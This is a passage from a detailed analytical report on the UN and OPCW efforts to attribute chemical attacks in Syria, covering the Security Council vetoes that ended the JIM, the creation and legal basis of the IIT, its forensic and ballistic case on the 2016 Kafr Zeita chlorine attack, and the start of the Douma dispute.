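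The two sides also disagreed about what should follow a finding. Russia wanted the Syrian government to investigate the incidents itself, under the Convention's article on national implementation. Other members replied that the council had created the JIM because that article is not enough when the state itself is a suspect. This is convincing, since a government that had gassed its own citizens would be unlikely to report it.

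Hours before the JIM's mandate was due to expire, all 15 members of the Security Council voted for resolution 2314, which extended the mandate to 18 November (UN Security Council, *7798th meeting*, 2016). Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, who chaired the meeting, said the JIM's work had revealed "systemic shortcomings" that members should now discuss. On 17 November the council unanimously adopted resolution 2319, which renewed the mandate for a year. Samantha Power, the US ambassador, thanked Russia for the spirit in which it had negotiated (UN Security Council, 2016).

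Russia won relatively few concessions in the text. The resolution encouraged the JIM to consult the council's committee on sanctions against al-Qaida and the Islamic State, and to ask states in the region about armed groups' involvement in chemical attacks. But the JIM's investigations remained limited to Syria.

The delay did more harm than the new wording. Security Council Report's *January 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2017) concluded that uncertainty about the JIM's future had made it hard to plan and hire staff, which disrupted its work for several months. The British ambassador, Matthew Rycroft, later told the council that the JIM's staff had left and that it had been unable to operate for some months. Uruguay's ambassador, Elbio Rosselli, said the gap lasted six months and that people needed to know whether they would still have their jobs in a month. The JIM was so small that losing even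 a few people would have hampered its work.

Russia's objections do not fully explain the disruption, because the JIM had already closed its office in The Hague before the dispute over renewal peaked. The one-year term would probably have caused some disruption even if the Security Council had agreed about Syria.

### Three vetoes in less than a month

The same argument returned in October 2017, and this time it ended the JIM. The council voted on four drafts.

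| Date | Sponsors | What the draft would have done | For–against–abstaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | United States and 40 other states | Renewed the mandate for a year without changing it | 11–2–2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | France, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States | Renewed it for a year, with new language on standards and access | 11–2–2 | Russian veto |
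| 16 November | Bolivia, with Russian and Chinese support | Renewed it for a year, required site visits and reopened two findings | 4–7–4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November | Japan | Renewed it for 30 days while the Secretary-General prepared proposals for reform | 12–2–1 | Russian veto |

Bolivia joined Russia in voting against all three of the vetoed drafts. China abstained on each of them.

The first draft, the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2017), would simply have extended the JIM's mandate. Its many sponsors included Albania, Qatar and South Korea. The United States brought it to a vote two days before the JIM was due to report on Khan Shaykhun, so that the JIM's survival would not depend on its findings. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, proposed waiting until 7 November so that members could read and discuss the report before deciding on an extension, according to the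 United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. He added that Russia would accept clear and incontrovertible evidence of guilt. The council rejected the delay by eight votes to four, with three abstentions.

Russia's proposal to see the report before voting on renewal would have let an ally of the accused decide the JIM's future after learning whom the JIM had blamed, though most organisations do review a body's work before funding more of it. Rycroft called the proposal a cynical attempt to link the mandate to the report. Nebenzia replied that the vote would have no effect on the JIM's work, and that the council should not consider sympathy for its staff. He was right that the mandate still had more than three weeks to run, but after what had happened in 2016, the worry about staff was practical.

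The JIM blamed the Syrian government two days later, and Russia rejected the finding.

### The rival drafts of November

On 2 November the United States and Russia circulated competing texts. According to Security Council Report, the first American version described the JIM's evidence as sufficient, credible and reliable. The final version, the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2017), had seven sponsors and only took note of the JIM's reports and conclusions. It stressed "high methodological standards", called on all parties to pause fighting where investigators needed access, and encouraged the JIM to tell the council when it could not safely reach a site. It would still have let the investigators decide how to investigate.

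Nebenzia set out the main provisions of the Russian text at the UN Security Council's *8105th meeting* (2017):

- The JIM would have to work at the scene of each attack and tell the council immediately about any problem with access.
- If it could not reach a site, it would hold back its results until a full investigation became possible.
- The Khan Shaykhun case would stay open until investigators had visited the town and taken samples at Sha'irat airbase.
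- The JIM would re-examine its finding on Sarmin.
- The Secretary-General would have 20 days to recommend ways of strengthening the JIM.

Nebenzia said that Russia wanted to keep the JIM but that the American draft would entrench the mechanism's flaws. He repeated Russia's objections to the JIM's evidence and argued that its investigations had to meet the standards of the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also recalled the false American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Those claims are a fair reason to be wary of intelligence that one government supplies, but much of the case on Khan Shaykhun rested on photographs, laboratory work and samples from Syria's own stockpile.

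Other countries shared some of Russia's concerns. Egypt, which had voted for the plain renewal in October, also wanted site visits and prompt sampling, and it abstained on both November texts. China said the American draft had some positive provisions but did not fully address members' legitimate concerns about working methods.

Nikki Haley, by then the US ambassador, replied that Russia had found fault with the JIM only when it blamed Syria, not when it blamed the Islamic State. We can infer a good deal about Russia's motives from this, but not that its criticisms were wrong. She and Ukraine's ambassador, Volodymyr Yelchenko, also complained that Russia was trying to micromanage the investigators and had never opened its draft to negotiation. Nebenzia answered that Russian experts had met their American colleagues at least three times.

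The rule on holding back results would have done the most damage, because whoever controlled the scene of an attack could have stopped the JIM from reporting on it by refusing entry or continuing to fight there. The Syrian government could have done this at an airbase, and the Nusrah Front could have done it in Khan Shaykhun. The crater in Khan Shaykhun was already under concrete, so waiting for a visit would have delayed the finding without adding much evidence. The demand for samples from Sha'irat was more reasonable, but the council could have asked for them without suspending the finding.

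Before the votes, the two sides argued about their order. Under its rules, the council votes on drafts in the order members submit them, so the Russian text came first. Nebenzia asked for it to go second, but the council rejected his request by seven votes to three, with five abstentions. He then withdrew the text. After Russia vetoed the American draft, Bolivia resubmitted the Russian one, which gave Russia the order it had wanted. Only Bolivia, China, Kazakhstan and Russia voted for the draft.

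### The last attempt

Japan's draft the next day offered the JIM 30 more days, during which the Secretary-General, with the OPCW, would propose a structure and methods "reflecting views of Security Council members". According to Haley, Japan had taken this provision almost word for word from the Russian text. The draft tested whether Russia objected mainly to the JIM's methods or to its continued existence. Egypt rejoined the majority, and Kazakhstan also voted in favour.

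At the UN Security Council's *8107th meeting* (2017), Nebenzia gave two reasons for his veto. Russia would not accept an extension unless the JIM's fundamental shortcomings were corrected first, and the Secretary-General could not reflect the views of members who disagreed completely. The second reason had some merit, but the draft would have committed Russia to only one more month, and Russia could have vetoed whatever came next. Its refusal is hard to reconcile with a wish to reform the JIM, unless reform meant removing the JIM's leaders before it did any more work. Nebenzia did say that the leaders had disgraced themselves over Khan Shaykhun.

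He also blamed the three Western permanent members, saying they had "effectively vetoed" the Russian text the day before. Sanders-Zakre notes in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* that the text received four of the nine votes it needed. It would therefore have failed even if all three had abstained.

Two more proposals failed that evening. Italy, which held the council's presidency, drafted a letter asking the Secretary-General to keep the JIM's offices and administration in place until 31 December. Sweden and Uruguay circulated a compromise that would have extended the mandate for a full year and added new language on investigative standards. Russia opposed both, and the mandate expired at midnight. Sweden had earlier suggested an alternative draft to the other elected members, but most were reluctant to take it up. An earlier compromise might have had a better chance, although some members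 doubted that Russia had ever been serious about keeping the JIM.

Security Council members vetoed six draft resolutions in 2017, the most in any year since 1988. Five of them concerned chemical weapons in Syria, including one in February that would have imposed sanctions. When the JIM closed, the OPCW was still examining some 60 alleged attacks, and no international body had the job of naming who had carried them out.

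### Two more failures in April 2018

The council tried to create a successor after the attack on Douma on 7 April 2018. Three days later it voted on two drafts, each of which would have set up a body called the United Nations Independent Mechanism of Investigation. The American draft gave the investigators a year and let them identify the perpetrators themselves. Twelve members voted for it, Bolivia voted against it and China abstained, but Russia again used its veto.

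Under the Russian draft, the investigators would have gathered evidence, and the council would have judged who was responsible. Six members supported the draft, seven opposed it and two abstained. After a year, Russia could have closed the body that the American draft proposed, but its own draft would have let it veto any individual finding against Syria.

The council then rejected a second Russian draft, which backed the FFM's investigation in Douma but would not have given anyone the task of identifying the attacker. The draft needed nine votes to pass and received five, with four against and six abstentions.

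### The special session in The Hague

Supporters of attribution then turned to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. The United Kingdom led the effort and had its own reason to do so. In March, a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

On 30 May 2018 the United Kingdom and ten other members requested a special session of the Conference. The Convention requires one if a third of the members support the request, and at least a third did. The session met on 26 and 27 June. It was the OPCW's fourth special session, so its main decision is numbered C-SS-4/DEC.3.

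The Conference adopted the decision by 82 votes to 24, with Russia, China, Iran and Syria among those opposed. Abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds majority, so the threshold was 71 of the 106 votes cast. The proposal would have failed if 12 of its supporters had voted no.

The decision comfortably passed the required threshold, but its 82 supporters made up only about 42 per cent of the OPCW's 193 members, and 87 members did not vote for or against it. Unlike the JIM, which the Security Council had created unanimously, its replacement began with a divided Conference, so opponents could say from the start that much of the world had not endorsed it.

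The decision required the Secretariat to identify those who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It covered attacks that the FFM had determined happened or likely happened and on which the JIM had not issued a report. The new investigators could therefore examine old cases, but not Khan Shaykhun, on which the JIM had already reported. Ghouta was outside their mandate, as it had been outside the JIM's. The Secretariat would report to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and would preserve its information and give it to the IIIM for use in criminal cases. The Director-General created the IIT to do this work.

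The decision also allowed any member investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory to ask the Director-General for technical help in identifying the perpetrators. A government could use this provision after an assassination attempt like the one in Salisbury. It would not have helped Syrian victims, since the Assad government would have had to make the request.

### The fight over the budget

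The General Assembly had paid the JIM's salaries through the UN's regular budget, according to the *JIM Fact Sheet* (2017), so Russia could not veto that money in the Security Council. The IIT needed money from the OPCW's budget, which the Conference has to approve, so its opponents had another chance to stop it.

In November 2018, Russia and China proposed a group of experts to examine the June decision on attribution and its consequences for the OPCW, which would at least have slowed attribution. The Conference rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30. It then approved the 2019 budget, which included money for attribution, by 99 votes to 27. A conference to review the Convention ended that month without an agreed final document. Russia opposed the funding again in November 2019, and the Conference passed the next budget by 106 votes to 19.

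The IIT was still not entirely safe from its opponents, because a bloc with more than a third of the votes cast could have rejected the OPCW's budget. That would have threatened the rest of the organisation's work as well. Opponents of the 2019 budget cast 27 of the 126 votes and would have needed 43 to block it, whereas Russia's vote alone had been enough in the Security Council.

### May the Conference give the Secretariat this power?

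Russia and its allies have argued since 2018 that the Conference had no right to take the decision, however many members voted for it. The dispute is mainly about Article VIII of the Convention, which sets out what each organ of the OPCW may do.

Supporters rely on three of its paragraphs. Paragraph 19 lets the Conference decide "any questions, matters or issues" related to the Convention that a member raises, and mentions questions about the Secretariat's powers and functions. Paragraph 20 requires the Conference to review compliance, promote the treaty's purpose and oversee the Secretariat. Paragraph 37 requires the Secretariat to carry out the functions the Conference delegates to it.

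The argument from compliance is the best of these. A member that uses chemical weapons breaks Article I, and the Conference can hardly review compliance without knowing who carried out an attack. On this reading, the Secretariat only supplies facts, as it always has, and governments still make the political judgement.

Opponents reply that the Conference cannot delegate a function that the Convention never created, although paragraph 37 does not state this limit. The Convention gives no organ the task of naming perpetrators, and the negotiators could have added it to the rules for investigating alleged use. Opponents also note that Article VIII assigns compliance concerns to the Executive Council, which must consult the member involved and can take grave and urgent cases to the UN. Russia goes further and argues that only the Security Council may assign responsibility for a chemical attack.

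If the opponents are right, members would have to amend the treaty to create an attribution body. An amendment fails if a single member votes against it, so Syria could have blocked any body likely to accuse it. Under the opponents' interpretation, attribution would have depended on the consent of the accused state or, by Russia's argument, on the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The opponents may still have read the text correctly, since treaties often protect states in inconvenient ways.

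The decision was worded to meet the objection. It instructed the Secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting all information potentially relevant to the origin of the weapons, which echoes the Convention's rule for reports on alleged use. This gives attribution some basis in the Convention, but an incomplete one, because the origin of a weapon and the identity of its user are separate facts, as the JIM had acknowledged about the sarin in Khan Shaykhun.

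Supporters also have a precedent in the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM). The Convention does not mention the FFM either, but Russia accepted it, so Russia had already agreed that the Secretariat could do work in Syria that the treaty did not spell out. The precedent is limited, though, because Syria consented to the FFM but not to the IIT.

The supporters have the stronger case when the suspect is a member state, because attribution helps the Conference carry out its express duty to review compliance. Their case is weaker when the suspect is an armed group such as the Islamic State, which is not a party to the treaty and cannot breach it. Even then, identifying the attacker may show whether a member state helped the group or failed to enforce the ban.

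No court has settled the question. The Conference or the Executive Council could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorised the request, but neither has done so. The majority continued the work, and the Assad government refused to recognise the decision or deal with the IIT.

### The two bodies compared

| | JIM | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Security Council resolution 2235 (2015), adopted unanimously | Conference decision C-SS-4/DEC.3 (2018), adopted by 82 votes to 24 |
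| Who can end it | Any permanent member of the Security Council, by vetoing a renewal | The Conference, by consensus or a two-thirds vote; more than a third of the votes cast could also defeat the budget that pays for it |
| Scope | Attacks in Syria that the FFM found had happened or likely happened | The same, but only where the JIM had issued no report |
| Access | Resolution 2235 obliged Syria to grant full access, but the JIM could not force it to comply | Relies on members' general duty to cooperate with the OPCW and on Syria's duties under resolution 2118; the Assad government refused to deal with it |
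| Who receives the report | The Security Council, with the OPCW's Executive Council informed | The OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General; the IIIM receives information for criminal cases |

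## How the Investigation and Identification Team builds a case

The IIT began work in June 2019, a year after the vote in The Hague, and by January 2026 it had published five reports on seven attacks. It attributed six to Syrian government forces and one to the Islamic State. Its fifth report, OPCW (2026), concerns a chlorine attack outside the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The case shows the method well because the investigators had the weapon and set out their reasoning step by step. It was also the first case in which a Syrian government cooperated with them.

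### Choosing the case

The IIT's June 2019 list of incidents did not include Kafr Zeita, because the FFM did not report on the attack there until 31 January 2022. When the IIT later selected it, it considered the severity of the attack, the amount of apparently reliable information, the chemical used, similar attacks and the reliability of the witnesses.

The IIT more likely chose this case for the quality of its evidence than for its severity, since nobody died. The OPCW had kept the chlorine cylinder in its custody since 12 April 2017, so the IIT could measure and sample it. Like the JIM's cases, the IIT's seven cases are not a representative sample of the war's chemical attacks.

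### The attack

In late August 2016 about 15 armed groups began an offensive towards the city of Hama, partly to relieve opposition forces in Aleppo. By September they held villages within 13 km of Hama airbase, the air force's main base in the area. One of the groups, Jaysh al-Izza, occupied caves in a valley 4 km from the centre of Kafr Zeita, about 300 metres from an underground hospital.

Between 19:00 and 19:40 on 1 October, spotters (local people who watched for aircraft and listened to pilots' radio traffic) warned that a helicopter was coming. Witnesses heard an impact but no loud explosion, then smelled something like chlorine cleaning products. A yellow gas cylinder had hit the ground beside two ventilation openings on top of the caves and tumbled down the slope. The IIT identified 62 people with symptoms, at least 35 of whom received hospital treatment. The team acknowledged that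 such symptoms can have causes other than chlorine.

The Assad government's argument that a chemical attack on an open valley would have been militarily futile is not very convincing, because chlorine sinks into caves, where fighters had some protection from ordinary bombs. The wind was also light. It measured about 1 metre per second in Latakia, on the coast, but witnesses in Kafr Zeita described calm weather too.

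At least 14 witnesses described a dark yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, but the sun had set at 18:16, at least 44 minutes before the attack. The IIT reported both facts without commenting on the discrepancy. It interviewed people about eight years after the event, and they may have misremembered the light or picked up the detail from one another. The discrepancy is a reason for caution about what witnesses recalled seeing, but the physical evidence does not depend on their memories.

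### The scenarios and the evidence

The IIT considered four explanations:

- Somebody released a chemical in the valley and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack. The victims' symptoms were real.
- Nobody used a chemical weapon. Somebody planted an empty commercial cylinder, and people pretended to be ill for fabricated videos.
- An aircraft dropped a chemical weapon.
- Somebody fired or released a chemical weapon in some other way.

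Both versions with a planted cylinder are forms of the staging hypothesis. For every scenario, the team also asked whether a chain of command had organised the operation or a rogue unit had acted alone.

The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. The FFM had collected 29 of the statements and one of the samples during its own investigation. The IIT took the other 12 samples from the cylinder in October 2024. Nine outside experts and specialists who had not worked on the case before helped the investigators.

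The JIM had accepted the FFM's evidence "as is", but the IIT obtained the laboratories' underlying data, took new samples and hired new experts, so an error by the FFM was less likely to carry over into the attribution. The IIT is still not an outside check on the FFM, because both belong to the OPCW's Secretariat. Since June 2025 the Secretariat has run both kinds of investigation through a single Office of Special Missions, according to the OPCW's progress report of March 2026. The same report lists 28 states and the European Union as contributors to a trust fund for the Syria missions, with €64 million in contributions and pledges. Nearly all the contributors are Western countries or their close partners. A hostile government can complain about this, though it isn't evidence of bias in the laboratory work.

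### Chlorine in rust, paint and brass

Chlorine gas reacts with many materials, and the IIT looked for its effects in three parts of the cylinder.

When chlorine corrodes steel, it leaves chloride in the rust. Rust from an inland area such as Kafr Zeita normally contains almost none. Two laboratories found 2.9 milligrams of chloride per gram of rust inside the cylinder, as expected if it had stored chlorine. On the outside, they measured 1.4 and 1.9 milligrams at the neck but only 0.2 and 0.3 on the body. The roughly sevenfold difference fits a leak from the broken valve at the top. Rust on the base contained 0.6 milligrams, which does not fit this pattern, possibly because the cylinder tumbled down a slope while it was leaking.

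The yellow paint contained fatty acids, and chlorine attaches to these to form a compound called DCOA. The IIT commissioned research to find this marker and develop a way to measure it. Paint at the base of the neck contained 21 times as much DCOA as paint on the body. Bleach can also produce DCOA, so the paint shows contact with some reactive form of chlorine but does not prove that it was chlorine gas.

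The brass valve provided the missing evidence. Yellow brass is a mixture of copper and zinc. Chlorine gas draws out the zinc and leaves a reddish layer of nearly pure copper. A photograph taken about 15 hours after the attack shows a red-brown surface where the valve had snapped. A forensic laboratory later found that the surface layer was about 95 per cent copper and the metal underneath was 62 per cent. In experiments, brass turned the same colour after 30 minutes in chlorine gas. Bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid turned it only slightly brown within a day.

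The valve's colour also shows roughly when the gas reached it, because a pale crust soon covers the exposed copper. On the cylinder from the 2018 attack on Saraqib, the crust was clear in a photograph taken two weeks after the attack. The valve at Kafr Zeita was still red-brown on 2 October 2016, so the gas must have reached it recently. The IIT knew of no other attack nearby from which somebody could have taken a freshly used cylinder. This is good evidence that the cylinder was not reused from another attack, though comparison with one other valve cannot date the exposure very precisely.

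The team argued that faking all these traces would have required highly skilled chemists and several different chemicals. That is a strong argument against the theory that someone staged the attack with an empty cylinder. It doesn't rule out someone carrying a full cylinder into the valley and breaking it open, because the escaping gas would have left genuine traces. The traces therefore show that the cylinder released chlorine, but not how it got there.

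### The fall of the cylinder

The cylinder is 137 cm long and 35 cm across, and it was designed to hold up to 160 kg of chlorine. Its top has bulged and split. A ballistics expert simulated impacts on rocky soil and found that this damage required a speed of 120 metres per second, or 432 km/h, at an angle within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the ground.

Even without air resistance, an object falling from rest needs about 730 metres to reach that speed. The sides of the valley are 20 to 30 metres high, and there were no tall buildings nearby. A 30-metre drop would bring the cylinder to about 24 metres per second. The public report gives no margin of error for the expert's estimate, but it would have to be five times too high for someone to have caused the damage by pushing the cylinder off the ridge.

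A deliberate explosion doesn't explain the damage well either. The FFM had found no traces of explosives, and the expert thought that reproducing the bulge would have been extremely complex. This is the best evidence against staging, because it applies whether the cylinder was full or empty.

The IIT also ruled out a weapon fired from the ground. The cylinder had no sign of a rocket motor and was much larger than the improvised rockets known from the war. To fire it, an artillery piece would have needed a barrel at least five to ten times wider than a modern field gun's.

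That left aircraft. Another expert ran more than 40,000 computer simulations of the fall, with release heights from 100 to 2,200 metres and speeds from 10 to 300 metres per second. Three kinds of flight could have caused the observed impact:

- a helicopter moving slowly, at 10 metres per second, and more than 800 metres up
- a helicopter near its top speed of 70 metres per second and more than 550 metres up
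- a plane flying at 110 metres per second, no higher than 150 metres.

The IIT rejected the plane for three reasons. Twenty direct witnesses said they had seen or heard a helicopter. The steel straps around the cylinder were too weak to hold it reliably under a wing, so a crew had probably pushed it out of a cargo bay. A plane would have had to fly unusually low and slowly to drop a single cylinder.

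The team added that a plane would have needed to fly from north-west to south-east, which did not match the flight paths witnesses described. This argument is shaky because the report describes the ground along the plane's path as rising in one passage and falling in another. The slope matters because a cylinder dropped from a low plane would arrive at a shallow angle and would need to hit rising ground to cause the damage. The witness accounts and the weak straps still make a helicopter much more likely than a plane.

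### Why a new design counted against staging

Metal remains near the impact point came from a homemade cradle with fins. The IIT reconstructed a munition with three fins and a steel cap on the nose, which would have made the cylinder fall nose first and break open. The valve lacked its usual protective cap, so it was more likely to snap.

As far as the IIT knew, the October 2016 attack was the first chemical attack in Syria to use a cylinder in such a cradle. The team later found substantially the same design at Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma, and concluded that it had become the government's standard chlorine munition. Someone who wanted to frame the government in 2016 would probably have copied a weapon it already used, because they could not have known which design it would adopt later.

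This is a clever argument, but someone who believes that the same opposition group staged all these attacks would also expect the same design every time. The argument therefore works only if government forces carried out at least one of the later attacks, and critics dispute the Douma finding in particular. At Kafr Zeita, the argument supports a case that already has good physical evidence against staging.

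### From 13 airbases to one

The IIT inferred from the munition's size and the way the crew must have dropped it that the aircraft was an Mi-8/17, a Soviet-designed transport helicopter. The team then examined 13 airbases within the helicopter's range.

| Step | Airbases left |
|---|---|
| Airbases within range of an Mi-8/17 | 13 |
| Excluding six that opposition forces held, since none was known to fly crewed aircraft | 7 |
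| Excluding Aleppo airport, which was too close to the front line for such a mission | 6 |
| Excluding two where satellite images showed no Mi-8/17s around the time of the attack | 4 |
| Excluding Khmeimim, Al-Shayrat and T4 on the basis of witnesses and military analysis | 1 (Hama) |

The last step, tracing the helicopter to a base, is the weakest. Satellite images could show where helicopters were based, but not which one took off that evening. The IIT relied on witnesses, including at least five spotters around Hama, and on analysis by former pilots and military experts. It acknowledged that the spotter network there was new and not yet fully working. It also had recordings that supposedly captured the pilot talking to flight control at Hama, but could not authenticate them. Hama is the most plausible origin because it was the closest of the four bases, at 34 km, and was at the centre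 of the battle. But the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that an aircraft dropped the cylinder.

The helicopter could also have been Russian, because Russia flew Mi-8/17s in Syria and its air force shared control of the airspace over Kafr Zeita. The IIT said it had no information that anyone other than the Syrian air force had operated this helicopter. That is a fairly weak reason by itself to rule Russia out, since the team never obtained a full record of flights in the area. The munition is more persuasive evidence, because the IIT had linked the same design to the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian government unit, in three later attacks. A witness and documents also indicated that the air force had put several of the Hama helicopters under this unit's control.

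The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force Mi-8/17 helicopter from Hama, under the control of the Tiger Forces, had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on the caves.

### What "reasonable grounds" demands

The IIT uses "reasonable grounds" as its standard of proof, as commissions of inquiry and other international fact-finding bodies commonly do. As the IIT applies it, the standard requires a sufficient and reliable body of information, but not proof beyond reasonable doubt, which prosecutors must provide in many criminal courts. The IIT does not attach a probability to the standard. It looked for agreement between different kinds of evidence and assessed them together. It also asked whether another plausible explanation could account for all the evidence, and found none in the Kafr Zeita case.

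The IIT applied the same phrase to claims backed by evidence of very different strength. The evidence that an aircraft dropped a chlorine cylinder would probably satisfy a stricter standard, but the claim that the helicopter flew from Hama under the Tiger Forces depends much more on testimony, patterns and documents that outsiders cannot check. As with the JIM's reports, readers have to work out this difference from the details.

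### What the team could not do

The IIT could not compel anyone to give evidence. It wrote to the Assad government about Kafr Zeita in June 2024 and never received an answer. It checked that government's public denials against the evidence and found nothing concrete to support them.

The investigators also never reached the valley. The Assad government kept them out of Syria, and after its fall, security and logistical problems prevented a visit before the investigation ended. By then a visit would probably have added little, because more than eight years had passed and an explosion had destroyed the underground hospital in 2021. A visit in the first days after the attack might have produced soil samples, the rest of the cradle and perhaps a second cylinder, since the team could say only that the helicopter had dropped "at least one".

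The team got further up the chain of command than the JIM had. It had information that the army's General Command, under the president's authority, had delegated the use of chlorine to operational commanders. The head of Air Force Intelligence passed requests for chemical weapons to the units that arranged delivery and loading. The IIT could not establish who gave the order for this attack, but it found no sign that a rogue unit had acted alone. Syrian state media reported that the army's chief of staff had visited a command post 28 km away on the day of the attack. That is suggestive, but such a visit is not unusual during a major battle.

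The public version of the report blacks out the commanders' names and even Assad's. Member states can read the redacted passages in a classified annex.

The IIT cannot convict anyone or rule that Syria broke the Convention. Those decisions belong to courts and to the OPCW's member states. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that prosecutors in Syria need evidence and a particular attack before they charge a detainee over chemical weapons. The IIT has identified an attack and supplied a good deal of evidence, but prosecutors would still have to connect a defendant to the attack, which is why the missing order to carry it out matters most in court.

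### Five reports and their delays

In its first report, the IIT blamed the Syrian air force for using sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah, according to Space War's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). The table lists all five reports.

| Place and date of attack | Agent | Perpetrator | Report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian government forces | 8 April 2020 | 3 years |
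| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian government forces | 12 April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian government forces | 27 January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | 22 February 2024 | 8 years 5 months |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian government forces | 21 January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

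Each of these reports took longer than the JIM's slowest finding, which came 30 months after the attack. The reasons differ from case to case. At Ltamenah, about 27 of the 36 months passed before the IIT started work, mostly because governments disagreed about whether anyone should name perpetrators at all. The two longest delays break down as follows, in approximate months.

| Stage | Marea | Kafr Zeita |
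|---|---|---|
| From the attack to the FFM's report | 77 | 64 |
| From the FFM's report to the start of the IIT's investigation | 12 | 26 |
| From the start of the investigation to the IIT's report | 13 | 22 |

Most of the delay came before the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) reported. In the Kafr Zeita case, the FFM had the cylinder within seven months of the attack but took almost five more years to publish, so a lack of physical evidence does not explain the delay. However, the FFM also had dozens of other allegations to examine.

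Cases seem to have waited between the two teams because the IIT worked on one at a time. It opened the Marea case in January 2023, the month it published its Douma report, and turned to Kafr Zeita in March 2024, the month after it finished Marea. If that is right, a larger team could have shortened the wait considerably without new legal powers.

The Assad government's obstruction probably caused less of the delay than one might expect. It may have slowed the FFM, but the IIT did not wait for replies from Damascus. The obstruction more clearly limited the evidence, because investigators could not visit the sites and, until 2025, had no access to Syrian records.

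The Syrian government refused meaningful help even when the suspect was its enemy, the Islamic State. At Marea, the IIT concluded that Islamic State artillery had fired 122-mm shells filled with sulfur mustard, injuring at least 11 named people. The IIT's fourth report, OPCW (2024), states that Damascus ignored a request for cooperation in February 2023 and replied to a later one without answering the team's questions. Syria had reported the Islamic State's attack on Umm Hawsh to the OPCW while the JIM was operating, so its conduct over Marea suggests that it objected to the IIT itself, and not only to findings against its own forces. The IIT went through more than 20,000 files on Marea, including Islamic State documents and material from the dark web, and reached its finding without Syrian help.

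### What changed in 2025

On 8 February 2025, two months after Assad fled, a member of the IIT entered Syria for the first time, as part of a delegation led by the OPCW's Director-General. President Ahmed al-Sharaa promised full support and unrestricted access. The IIT sent the new authorities its questions about Kafr Zeita in May and held meetings in Syria in June and September. During the September visit, Syrian officials gave the team information and original documents, the first time any Syrian government had cooperated with an IIT investigation.

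The documents were of limited help. The only ones the IIT clearly identified as coming from the new authorities are flight records for Hama airbase on the day of the attack, and these do not show an Mi-8/17 taking off at the right time. Experts told the team that the Syrian military might well have left a chemical mission out of its official records to keep it secret.

This is plausible, but the missing entry still counts slightly against the finding, because an empty record is certain if no helicopter took off and only possible if one did. How much the gap matters depends on how often the air force hid such missions, which the IIT did not quantify. The other evidence of an air attack is strong enough to outweigh the gap, but it leaves more doubt about whether the helicopter came from Hama than the finding's wording implies.

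Al-Sharaa led the Nusrah Front earlier in the war, and findings against Assad's forces suit his new government politically, so investigators need to check its documents as carefully as they would have checked Assad's. In this instance, the authorities handed over records that did not help the case against the old government, which makes tampering less likely.

The Secretariat has received much more material since the IIT finished its work on Kafr Zeita. In December 2025 it asked Syria for any information that could help identify the perpetrators in the remaining incidents on the 2019 list. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March. The boxes went to the Secretariat as a whole, which was still analysing the documents in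 May. Its staff had left Syria on 17 March because of security threats but had since returned.

In October 2026 Nidal Sheikhani, the head of a Syrian documentation centre, said Syria had submitted around 100,000 documents. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency, quotes him as saying that they cover the people who ordered chemical attacks. He also said Syria had provided lists of witnesses that the IIT wanted. If he is right, the documents could help the IIT identify who ordered particular attacks, which neither it nor the JIM had managed to do.

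## The dispute over the Douma findings

The IIT's most disputed finding concerns Douma, a city about 10 km north-east of Damascus. Two OPCW inspectors objected to how the organisation had investigated the attack there, and Russia and Syria used the inspectors' objections to argue that rebels had staged it.

In early April 2018, Douma was the last part of eastern Ghouta that opposition forces held after five years of siege. Talks on its surrender broke down on 6 April and heavy air strikes resumed. Reports of a chemical attack on two apartment buildings spread the next evening. On the morning of 8 April Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that controlled the city, negotiated its surrender. Syria and Russia have argued that a chemical attack would have been pointless, but people familiar with the talks told the IIT that pressure on civilians after the attack played a key role in the group's decision.

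### The two findings

The FFM's inspectors reached one building 14 days after the attack and the other after 18, while Russian military police guarded both. They collected 64 samples. In its final report of 1 March 2019, the FFM found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical contained reactive chlorine, a term that also covers the active ingredient in bleach, and was "likely molecular chlorine", or chlorine gas. The FFM thought it "possible" that the gas had come from two yellow industrial cylinders found in the buildings. The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* reports that the FFM found no evidence of nerve agents, though some parties to the war had alleged their use.

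The IIT went much further in its third report, OPCW (2023). It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force Mi-8/17 helicopter, flying from Dumayr airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, had dropped the cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. One cylinder broke open on a rooftop and killed 43 people whom the IIT could name: 7 men, 17 women and 19 children. The other went through the roof of an empty building and ended up on a bed, leaking slowly.

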